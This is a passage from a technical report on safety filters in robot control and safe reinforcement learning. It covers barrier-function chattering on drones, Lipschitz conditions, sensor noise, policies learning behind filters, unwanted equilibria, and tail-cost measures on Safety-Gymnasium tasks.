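Σ 0.85ʲ |π(xⱼ) − uⱼ|², for j from 0 to M − 1

It estimates the future proposals π(xⱼ) by running the policy on the model. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends on the constraints, not the objective. After the system takes the first step of a valid plan, the remaining steps, followed by the known controller, still form a valid plan, regardless of the objective used to choose it.

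The main test used a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. A classical controller was set to fly it back and forth, 1.5 metres to either side of a centre point, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres of that point and below 0.5 metres per second. Near the boundary, the one-step filter made the drone swing an average of 16.3 centimetres peak to peak. A filter that looked ten steps ahead reduced this to 3.6 centimetres. The table gives averages over five flights per filter. "Jerkiness" is the overall rate of change of the commands, and it was 2.6 without a filter.

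| Filter | Jerkiness | Total correction | Largest correction | Steps corrected, of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.3 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Two steps | 23.2 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |
| One step, with a penalty on changes | 15.9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |

The ten-step filter corrected the drone two and a half times as often as the one-step filter, but more gently, and its corrections totalled about a third less. Intervening earlier restricts the policy somewhat. The cruder remedy in the last row penalises every change in the action. In a separate simulation, this penalty distorted a fast but safe manoeuvre that the other filters left unchanged.

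Despite the chattering, the drone stayed within the limit in these flights because the filter allowed for large model errors and so turned it back well before the real boundary. The one-step filter also chattered in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, where the model was almost exact, so model error wasn't the cause. In those simulations, looking 2, 5 and 10 steps ahead lengthened the computation by about 7, 22 and 60 per cent respectively. Looking ahead also requires simulating the policy, which rules out a human pilot.

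### When the action drops out of the constraint

A barrier filter can only work through L_g h, the effect of the action on h. In some states this effect is zero. Consider a vehicle with position p and speed v whose action u is its acceleration, and let

h = 1 − p² − 2v²

The safe set is an ellipse. Since v is the rate of change of p and u is the rate of change of v,

ḣ = −2pv − 4vu

When the vehicle is at rest, v is zero and u has no effect on ḣ. At p = −1 and v = 0, on the boundary of the safe set, the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the filter accepts any action. But the vehicle stays in the safe set after a short step only if u is between 0 and about 0.5. If the policy proposes −1, the filter accepts it and the vehicle leaves the safe set.

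The states nearby are just as troublesome. Suppose that the vehicle is close to p = −1 and moving outwards at a small speed ε, and that γ(h) = 2h. The constraint is then approximately

u ≥ 0.5 − h/(2ε)

At ε = 0.001, a vehicle slightly inside the edge (h = 0.003) may accelerate at −1. On the edge it must accelerate at 0.5 or more, and slightly outside (h = −0.003) at 2 or more. Each of these changes in h corresponds to a shift in position of only 0.0015, so the policy's push and the filter's hard correction can alternate over a tiny distance.

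Brunke and colleagues show that such states exist whenever one smooth function describes a bounded safe set and the action always pushes in the same direction, as it does in many physical systems. The set's boundary has a furthest point in any direction at right angles to the push. At that point the boundary runs parallel to the push, so the action has no immediate effect on h.

In their earlier paper, Brunke and colleagues tested this on a Crazyflie drone with a filter meant to stop it from falling to the floor. The uncertified controller commanded a thrust 5 per cent below hovering thrust. Near zero vertical speed, the filtered thrust jumped between 14 per cent below hovering thrust and 37 per cent above it, and the drone left its safe set. The main cause seems to have been the vanishing L_g h rather than slow sampling. The drone's filter updated only every 0.167 seconds, but a similar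 simulated system also chattered and left its safe set with updates every millisecond.

The same paper offers three remedies, all of which kept the drone within its original safe set:

- **A pull towards a backup.** The filter adds a penalty for departing from a known safe action, with weight r/|L_g h|². At r = 75, the value used on the drone, the backup has as much weight as the policy at a vertical speed of 3.6 centimetres per second, and more below that. This needs almost no extra computation and reduced the swings in thrust to about 2 per cent of the drone's weight. The danger is that the backup never gives control back. Here the backup was hovering, which keeps a stationary drone stationary.
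- **A rotated safe set.** Turning the ellipse by 30 degrees moves the troublesome states to places where the policy happens to be harmless. The drone passed through them and came to hover without chattering. Someone has to locate these states in advance, though, and check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier.
- **Flat boundaries.** Five linear constraints replace the ellipse, each of which depends on the thrust in every state. The chattering disappeared, but the new set gives up a large part of the original one, and every constraint added for a closer fit takes more computation. The drone also strayed briefly outside the smaller set.

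The follow-up paper replaces the ellipse with the overlap of two larger ones, shifted in opposite directions along the speed axis. When the vehicle is at rest, one barrier limits its acceleration in one direction and the other limits it in the opposite direction, so at least one constraint always depends on the action. For the simulated vehicle above, the overlap covers about four fifths of the original ellipse.

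On a real drone with 60 updates a second, the single-barrier filter oscillated and broke the limit, while the two-barrier filter stayed within it. Brunke and colleagues repeated their simulation at 100 updates a second, a rate too low for their guarantee to apply, and the two-barrier filter behaved much as it had at 10,000. The bound on T therefore seems much stricter than necessary in practice.

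### When a filtered action is Lipschitz continuous

A filtered action is locally Lipschitz if, around each state, the actions for any two nearby states differ by at most a constant times the distance between those states. This prevents tiny changes in the state from causing arbitrarily large changes in the action. The standard proof that a barrier filter keeps a system safe assumes this property because it ensures that each starting state leads to only one future path.

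Lipschitz continuity alone doesn't rule out chattering. The filtered speed a·s is Lipschitz with constant K = a, and at a = 15 the sampled robot still crossed its limit on every step. K also has to be small compared with the number of updates per second.

*Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) collects conditions under which a filter has the property. Its results use Slater's condition, which here means that some action satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. The table assumes smooth data and a quadratic program.

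| Condition at the state | Filtered action |
|---|---|
| The active constraints point in independent directions | Locally Lipschitz |
| Slater's condition holds and the action is a single number | Locally Lipschitz |
| Slater's condition holds and the action has several components | Continuous, but perhaps not locally Lipschitz |
| Slater's condition fails | Possibly discontinuous or unbounded |

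The vehicle at rest on the edge of its ellipse belongs in the last row because its constraint is 0 ≥ 0, which no action satisfies strictly.

A safety filter's output can jump even when its objective and constraint are smooth. For example, a filter that minimises ½u² − 2u subject to xu ≤ 0 returns u = 2 when x is zero or negative and u = 0 when x is positive. If x changes at the rate u − 1, it rises at speed 1 below zero and falls at speed 1 above it. This creates an unintended sliding mode at x = 0, where any real controller would chatter.

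The third row is the surprising one. Stephen Robinson published the classic example in 1982. His problem has an action with four components and a state (x₁, x₂), and it minimises ½|u|² subject to

- u₃ − u₂ ≥ 1
- u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1
- u₃ − u₁ ≥ 1
- u₃ + u₁ + x₁u₄ ≥ 1 + x₂

The best action can change much faster than the state, even though the problem has smooth data, an objective with a single minimum, and an action, (0, 0, 2 + |x₂|, 0), that satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. For positive x₁, and x₂ between 0 and x₁²/2, the best u₄ is x₂/x₁. Moving the state from (z, 0) to (z, z²/2) therefore changes u₄ from 0 to z/2, which is 1/z times the change in the state. This ratio is 100 at z = 0.01 and grows without bound as z shrinks.

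The cause is easier to see in a two-component version with the constraints u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂. When x₁ is small, the two boundary lines are almost parallel. They cross at u₂ = x₂/x₁, so a slight shift of one line moves the crossing a long way.

Mestres and colleagues show that this can matter for safety. They let x₁ grow at a constant rate of ½, let x₂ change at the rate u₄, and call the set where x₂ ≤ 0 safe. u₄ is zero everywhere on the edge of this set, so nothing there pushes the state out. Yet two paths from the origin satisfy the equations. One stays on the edge, and the other immediately leaves the safe set along x₂ = t²/8.

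They also show that this cannot happen if the filtered action is continuous and the barrier condition holds slightly outside the safe set as well as inside it. Every path that starts in the set then stays there, even if several paths are possible from the same starting point. A barrier filter that also corrects small violations can therefore be safe in theory without being Lipschitz, but its steep response is still a problem for a sampled controller with noisy sensors.

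### A filter that is Lipschitz by construction

Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, avoid these conditions by shrinking the set of permitted actions. Their method starts from an action π_f(x) that is known to be safe and to change at a bounded rate with the state. It then works as follows:

1. Find r, the distance from π_f to the nearest constraint. Every action within r of π_f is safe.
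2. Draw an arrow from π_f to the policy's proposal.
3. If the arrow is longer than r, shorten it to r, and apply the action at its tip.

The filter's output changes at a bounded rate because the centre, the radius and the proposal all do. Once π_f is available, an explicit formula gives the output, so the filter needs no solver.

The method excludes some usable actions because a single nearby constraint limits the action in every direction. In the two-component example, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the smallest safe action has size 1, but the reformulated filter applies an action of size 1.55 with the π_f that the paper suggests. If π_f lies on a constraint, r is zero and the policy has no influence.

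Finding π_f can also take a lot of computation. One general choice is the analytic centre of the safe actions, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the distances to the constraints. Computing it means solving another optimisation problem at every step, and it reintroduces the need for Slater's condition. Agrawal and colleagues also propose a less restrictive set of actions, but whether it gives a Lipschitz filter is still a conjecture. They tested the method only on small analytic problems, including Robinson's, so there is no evidence yet of how much chattering it removes from a moving robot.

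### Sensor noise and delay

Even a well-behaved filter reacts to errors in its measurements. For the robot on a line, an error of 1 centimetre in s changes the permitted speed by 15 centimetres per second when a = 15. The amplification is worse if the filter has to differentiate the measurements. A 1-millimetre ripple in measured position at 10 cycles per second becomes a ripple of 6 centimetres per second in speed and 3.9 metres per second squared in acceleration.

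Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, argues that barrier filters are inherently prone to chattering because they respond only to the present instant. He proves that noise can make the filter output actions beyond any actuator's limits when h has to be differentiated several times before the action appears. The proof assumes that the filter computes these derivatives from the measured distance. This assumption fits the falling Crazyflie fairly well, since its speed was calculated by differentiating camera measurements of its position. A robot with a separate speed sensor should be less affected.

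Smoothing the measured distance before it reaches the filter can reduce chattering, but it adds delay. Suppose the smoothed distance moves towards the measured distance at a rate equal to the gap between them multiplied by p = 10 per second. If a robot approaches a wall at a steady 1 metre per second, the smoothed distance will be 10 centimetres too large, so the filter still receives a distance of 10 centimetres when the robot hits the wall. Smoothing can also remove the action from the constraint, so that it appears only after further differentiation.

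Malik instead smooths only the state-dependent part of the constraint and leaves the action term unchanged, so the filter keeps its immediate influence over h. The smoothing error has a known bound. For one smoothing stage, this bound is L/p, where L is the maximum rate at which the state-dependent part can change.

A larger p reduces delay but lets through more noise. At p = 10, one stage lets through 16 per cent of a ripple at 10 cycles per second. Raising p to 20 halves the bound on the error but lets through 30 per cent. Because the error never quite disappears, the guarantee covers a slightly larger set than the intended one. To respect the real limit, a designer has to set the filter's limit inside it, which reduces reward, as any safety margin does.

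In simulations of a system in which the action appears only in the third derivative, the method kept every run safe and reduced the total variation of the action by over 99 per cent compared with conventional barrier filters. The reduction was probably this large because noise so strongly dominated the conventional filters in that system. The method has not yet run on a physical robot.

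## How policies learn behind a safety filter

A policy trained without its safety filter keeps proposing actions that the filter must correct. One remedy is to leave the filter on during training, which also prevents accidents while the policy learns. However, the filter hides some of the differences between good and bad proposals, and the policy may come to depend on it.

### Many proposals, one outcome

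Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second. On one bend, the best speed is 0.3, and driving at speed v earns a reward of 1 − (v − 0.3)².

| Proposed speed | Applied speed | Reward with filter | Reward without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −1.89 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −6.29 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −12.69 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −21.09 |

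Without the filter, the slope of the reward at a proposal of 3 is −5.4, which pushes the policy to slow down. With the filter, every proposal from 1 to 5 earns 0.96, so the slope is zero and the policy doesn't change, even though a proposal of 0.3 would earn more.

Random variation in a policy's proposals helps it learn only when its average proposal is near the cap. If proposals vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy that proposes 1 on average goes below the cap 16 per cent of the time and can discover that slower is better. A policy that proposes 3 on average goes below it about once in 3.5 million proposals.

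*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect action aliasing. When an action has several components, the gradient vanishes only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions. If the filter caps forward and sideways speed at 0.5 each, it turns a proposal of (2, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.3), and the policy can still learn how fast to move sideways. A proposal of (2, 3) becomes the corner (0.5, 0.5), and small changes to either proposed speed have no effect.

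### Filter in the environment or in the policy

An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm uses only the proposed actions and their results. The engineer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm differentiates through it. The two designs give different gradients for a deterministic policy π with weights θ. Let Φ(x, u) be the filter's output when the policy proposes action u in state x, and let q be the critic, a second network that estimates the total reward following an action.

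Filter in the environment: ∇J = E[∇_θ π(x) · ∇_u q(x, u)]

Filter in the policy: ∇J = E[∇_θ π(x) · ∇_u Φ(x, u) · ∇_v q(x, v)], with v = Φ(x, u)

In the first design, the critic learns the value of proposals, and a perfect critic would be flat from 0.5 upwards. In the second, the critic learns only about safe actions and has a useful slope at 0.5, but the factor ∇_u Φ is exactly zero for any proposal above the cap. Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm in the second design, because in the first, a real critic's errors may leave some slope to follow.

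They also prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs, since both follow the same steps from state to proposed action to safe action to next state and differ only in how they group them. Every training update is also identical if both designs start from the same weights and the algorithm uses a stochastic policy, a critic that estimates only state values, and the standard advantage estimate, as advantage actor-critic (A2C) does. The analysis does not cover PPO or soft actor-critic.

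The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction, w|u − Φ(x, u)|², from the reward. At w = 1, a proposal of 3 incurs a penalty of 6.25, and the reward's slope of −5 pushes the proposal back towards the cap. This doesn't work when the filter is inside the policy, because the penalty's gradient is still multiplied by the filter's zero derivative. One alternative is to add the squared correction directly to the training loss, but this moves a proposal only as far as the boundary, where the correction becomes zero. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections and can also move the policy inside the boundary.

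They compared the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering to a goal around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns over seven training runs with TD3, which uses a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
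|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the filter in the environment did clearly better on three tasks, as the theory suggests. With remedies, a filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment, but training took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. The results for the remedies use the best of four penalty weights, which biases the comparison in their favor. The extra loss did best on navigation, where the best action usually lies on the boundary anyway.

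A penalty doesn't always help. In the environment design, it lowered returns on the pendulum and building tasks at all four weights. On the navigation task with A2C, a penalty weight of 1 raised the number of corrections from 57 per episode to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble on this task to the difficulty of weighing safety against progress, since an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal.

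### The best policy is still available

Aliasing affects how easily training finds a good policy, but it need not lower the best reward available. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The paper proves that if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running it with the same filter gives a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails. This is because the filter makes every proposed action safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

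The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the optimum, but aliasing can prevent this. It also assumes that the filter uses the largest safe set, whereas most practical filters use a smaller one. If the filter capped the robot at 0.2 on the bend, training could not get it to 0.3.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on modified Goal and Circle tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a car-like robot and five seeds. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each action, and it allowed no violations during training. Policies trained behind it earned at least as much reward as CPO and as soft actor-critic without a filter. They earned more on the Circle task, probably because the filter kept exploration away from the walls.

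### Reliance on the filter

In the speed example, a policy that proposes 5 behaves the same as one that proposes 0.5, as long as the filter stays on. If corrections carry no penalty, training doesn't favor the lower proposal, and the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. This works when corrections hurt task performance, but not when the corrected action is as good as any other, because triggering the filter then doesn't lower the policy's reward.

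Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence on a simulated Crazyflie drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, and the highest possible return was 250. They trained PPO with and without a predictive filter, then tested each policy with and without the filter. The filtered training also started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe.

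| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

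The four filtered policies looked similar with the filter on, but the two trained with small penalties could barely fly the course without it. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence on the filter on average and lowered return by about 3 points, but the standard deviation was 50, so some flights must still have gone badly. Without the filter, every policy sometimes broke the limits, though less often as the penalty rose.

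Penalising corrections also made the filtered flights smoother, which is the benefit most relevant to chattering. Training without a filter but with an ordinary penalty for violations achieved much of this improvement, cutting jerkiness from 16.4 to 4.7. Results were similar on a real drone flown with the filter on. The return was 264 after training with neither filter nor penalty, 312 with a violation penalty, and 316 with a filter and a correction penalty of 1. The stronger argument for filtered training is safety during learning. In the simulation, 0.2 per cent of training steps broke a limit with the filter, compared with 67 per cent or more without it.

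A policy's dependence on the filter is harder to remove when several robots share a space. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, wanted to drop the filter after training because a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, while each robot's policy took 0.6. In their hardest setting, three simulated robots crossed an arena with four obstacles. A soft actor-critic policy trained behind the filter still reached every goal without it, but 98.3 per cent of its episodes included at least one collision.

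Adding a penalty for corrections and a reward term based on the barrier lowered the collision rate to 44 per cent, but only 11 per cent of the robots reached their goals. The same method worked fairly well for a single robot, with collisions in 2.7 per cent of episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues blame the barrier term, which penalises any approach to a constraint, because every route through a crowd approaches one.

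They trace the dependence to two causes and treat each separately:

- **Aliased proposals.** The critic overrates unsafe proposals because the filter has always prevented their consequences. Implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the actions that the filter actually applied, reduced the collision rate from 98.3 to 8 per cent.
- **Missing states.** The filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy never learns how to respond to them. Gadipudi and colleagues generate such states artificially, compute the filter's answer to each, and train the policy to imitate it. With this step added, the policy had no collisions in 300 episodes.

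The imitation step seems to provide most of the safety, since soft actor-critic with the same step also had no collisions. With 16 robots, a number not used in training, implicit Q-learning alone led to a collision in every episode. The full method had collisions in 7 per cent of episodes and imitation alone in 2 per cent, though fewer robots reached their goals with imitation alone.

A small imitation error leads to a small violation. Suppose the filter would let h fall no faster than a·h, and the unfiltered policy exceeds this limit by at most ν. Then h can never drop below −ν/a, however long the robot runs, because the maximum rate of fall at that point is zero. At a = 5 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot goes at most 2 centimetres past the line. Gadipudi and colleagues prove this for robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration,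 as in the experiments above, the corresponding bound is too loose to be very useful, so the evidence is experimental.

### Stopping short of the goal

A filter can keep a system safe and still stop it from finishing its task. The simplest case is the robot on a line described earlier, which slows down as it nears its limit and never gets past it. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) uses the same filter as an introductory example. A robot on a line can't do any better, but a robot in a plane may have a way around the limit that the filter doesn't search for.

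Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the exact condition for such an unwanted equilibrium. Let F(x) be the rate at which the state would change without the filter, and g the effect of the action. For a filter that weights all action components equally, a point x* other than the goal is an equilibrium exactly when

h(x*) = 0 and F(x*) = δ g gᵀ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0

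The first part holds because the filter forbids any decrease in h only on the edge of the safe set, so a system that the filter holds at rest must be on that edge. The second part means that the filter's correction, which acts along g gᵀ∇h, cancels the policy's motion. For a robot whose control input is its velocity, the policy must therefore be commanding motion into the obstacle at right angles to its surface.

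In a simple example, the goal is at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centered at (0, 3). When the robot is at (x₁, x₂), the policy proposes the velocity (−x₁, −x₂), which points straight at the goal. A robot that starts at (0, 6) drives down to the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5), where the proposed velocity is (0, −4.5). This velocity points directly into the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. The equilibrium is a saddle, since a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal.

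Suppose the policy corrects sideways errors six times as strongly and proposes (−6x₁, −x₂). Without the obstacle, it would still reach the goal from anywhere. But near the top of the obstacle, the sideways pull towards x₁ = 0 is now stronger than the tendency to slide off, so the robot returns to (0, 4.5) after a small push. There are also saddles at about (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6), and a robot that touches the obstacle anywhere between them gets stuck at the top.

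Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, used these numbers with a controller that combines goal-seeking and the barrier in one quadratic program. In their simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, never reached its goal. (Their stability theorem requires a matrix to be positive in every direction, which fails in this example. Only the direction along the obstacle's edge matters.)

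Mestres and colleagues prove that one bounded obstacle in a plane always creates an odd number of unwanted equilibria, provided each is either stable or a saddle. There is always one more saddle than there are stable points, as in both examples. Any smooth controller that would reach the goal without the filter therefore has at least one unwanted equilibrium with it. A lone saddle does little harm because only robots on a single curve reach it and a little noise frees them, but a stable point can trap robots from a whole region. In three dimensions, a filtered system can also circle on the boundary forever.

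*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability from the Choice of Control Barrier* (Chen, Mestres et al., 2024) shows that choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove or move the equilibria. This is because the gradients of all such functions point in the same direction at any given point on the set's boundary, and the condition for an equilibrium there depends only on that direction. For a broad class of barrier functions, the choice doesn't change the stability of each equilibrium either.

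The remedy therefore has to change the goal-seeking part. Reis and colleagues rotate the function that guides the robot to its goal whenever that function's gradient lines up with the barrier's gradient near the edge of the safe set. In their simulations, every robot then reached the goal. This is consistent with the odd-number result, because their controller has to store its current rotation and a plain filter stores nothing of the kind. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) instead modifies the combined quadratic program, which removes all unwanted equilibria inside the safe set but only some of those on its boundary. Gadipudi and colleagues train their policy to imitate a controller's filtered actions, and they add a sideways component to that controller.

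Training with the filter active should also help, since a stuck robot receives little reward and the filter preserves the gradient along the obstacle's edge. The policy can therefore learn to steer sideways, which may turn a stable trap into a saddle point. But if the policy is a smooth function of position and would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter, there is still at least one point where the robot stops.

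## Average compliance and the most costly episodes

A safety filter checks every action, whereas a cost limit restricts only an average over episodes. Suppose a policy has 90 episodes with no cost and 10 that cost 100 each. Its mean cost is 10, below the usual limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to show why mean cost is a poor guide to a policy's worst episodes.

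A policy whose mean cost is exactly at the limit can be even more dangerous. Because costs are never negative, at most 1 in k episodes can cost k times the mean or more. With a mean of 25, half of all episodes could cost 50, a quarter could cost 100, or one in 40 could cost 1,000, which in a velocity task means speeding for the whole episode. Nearly every episode can also exceed the limit slightly. If 96 of 100 episodes cost 26 and the other four cost 1, the mean is exactly 25.

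### Measuring the worst tenth

Tail cost, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst stated fraction of episodes, here the worst tenth. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes doesn't exceed, then

CVaR₀.₁ = (1/0.1) ∫ q(u) du, for u from 0.9 to 1

Tetteh and Fleming estimate the tail cost by running a trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. In the example, this gives 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its tail cost is no higher than the limit on its mean cost.

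The worst tenth of episodes contributes a tenth of its average cost to the overall mean, so tail cost is at most ten times the mean. A ratio close to 10 means that nearly all of the cost came from those episodes.

Tail cost, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is estimated from only ten episodes in a 100-episode test. If a policy incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 200 on average and no cost in the others, its true tail cost is 50. But 61 per cent of 100-episode tests would include no costly episode and give an estimate of zero.

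Tail cost also does not show how cost is spread within an episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore measures the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. In its example, two paths have similar total cost, but the longest run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The errand robot's best policy chooses between its fast and slow runs with equal probability, so half of its episodes have a cost of 50, twice the limit.

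*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example in which the starting point also matters. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, for a reward and safety score of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 for both. The average safety score must be at least 0. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those, and its average reward is 0.5. The episodes that start on the right offset the unsafe moves. A policy without randomness can never move right, so its average reward is 0.25.

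*Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that, under a standard condition on the system, a problem with K limits on long-run average cost has an optimal policy that randomises in at most K states.

The timing of the random choice has a large effect on the tail. Suppose a robot can change speed instantly, and each step it spends speeding in a 1,000-step episode has a cost of 1. One policy speeds with probability 0.025 at every step. Another decides at the start, with the same probability, to speed for the whole episode. Both have the same mean reward and a mean cost of 25, but the tail cost is about 34 for the first and 250 for the second. An algorithm that considers only expected reward and expected cost would rank the two equally.

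For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that one random choice between deterministic policies at the start is enough. The system then follows the chosen policy forever, so an unlucky choice can keep it above the limit indefinitely. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by continuing to update the multiplier after training, and they prove that each run meets the requirements over the long term with probability one.

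### Offsetting without randomness

Even a deterministic policy can meet a limit on average cost while exceeding it in some episodes. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of rocks, which cause wheel damage at a cost of 10, while Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time.

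The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 otherwise. The average is 5, so the best policy takes tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, the rover enters a tunnel with an expected cost of 8 even though a route with no cost is open. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". To prevent it, they require that the cost so far plus the expected future cost stay within the limit at every point in a run. The rover then takes tunnel B when the sensor reports rocks. They prove that if at least one policy can meet this stricter requirement, the problem always has an optimal policy without randomness.

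In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models. Their cost measure can be negative, so a very harmless response can offset a harmful one. For example, costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. One experiment started with a model that met the average limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under that limit didn't make it safer. When they counted negative costs as zero, so that nothing could offset an unsafe response, the number of unsafe responses fell.

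### Tail costs on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the upper tail of episode costs for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, all with the Point robot and a cost limit of 25. FOCOPS, the only one of the five not described earlier in this report, first finds the best policy close to the current one, ignoring whether the network can represent it, and then trains the network to approximate it. Each row of the table averages one to four training runs.

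| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| Goal, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Goal, level 1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Goal, level 1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| Goal, level 2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
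| Goal, level 2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| Button, level 1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| Button, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Every tail cost exceeded the limit, but only CPO's result is a clear case of a policy that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail, because the other eight rows also exceed the limit on average. The worst tenth of CPO's episodes accounts for 13.9 of its mean cost of 19, so its other episodes average about 6.

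The tests used each policy's average action, with no random variation, and a new layout for every episode, so the costly episodes came from difficult layouts and starting positions.

Short training probably explains some of the excess, since these policies trained for a million steps. When Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian for 35 million steps, its mean cost on the level 1 Goal task was 25.5, compared with 55 here. They didn't report its tail cost.

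### Stronger constraints, lower returns

Tetteh and Fleming then examined 38 training runs with stricter constraints, 29 on the level 1 Goal task and nine on Button. The runs fall into four families:

- Thirteen used a learned estimate of the worst future violation. Some of these pursued reward only in states that the estimate classed as safe.
- Four gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input.
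- Twelve set the multiplier from the spread or tail of recent episode costs, instead of the mean.
- Nine predicted the whole distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalised its upper end.

In all four families, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, while tail cost on the Goal task stayed above about 130 and often rose. On Button, return was near zero at every setting and tail cost ranged from 200 to 420. In the families with a multiplier, only runs with a multiplier near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over the limit.

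A robot that earns no reward can still have a high cost, possibly because a robot that has stopped pursuing its goal can drift into a hazard and stay there, at a cost of 1 per step. Cost did build up over long stretches of the worst navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming plotted.

### Safe tails in locomotion

The velocity tasks gave much better results. The table shows mean return, with tail cost in brackets. OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's variant of soft actor-critic, and WCSAC is an earlier method that penalises an estimate of tail cost.

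| Task | OQ-SAC | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (0) | 2,756 (0) | 3,255 (597) | 3,146 (581) |
| Hopper | 877 (1) | 1,016 (180) | 1,164 (97) | 517 (18) |
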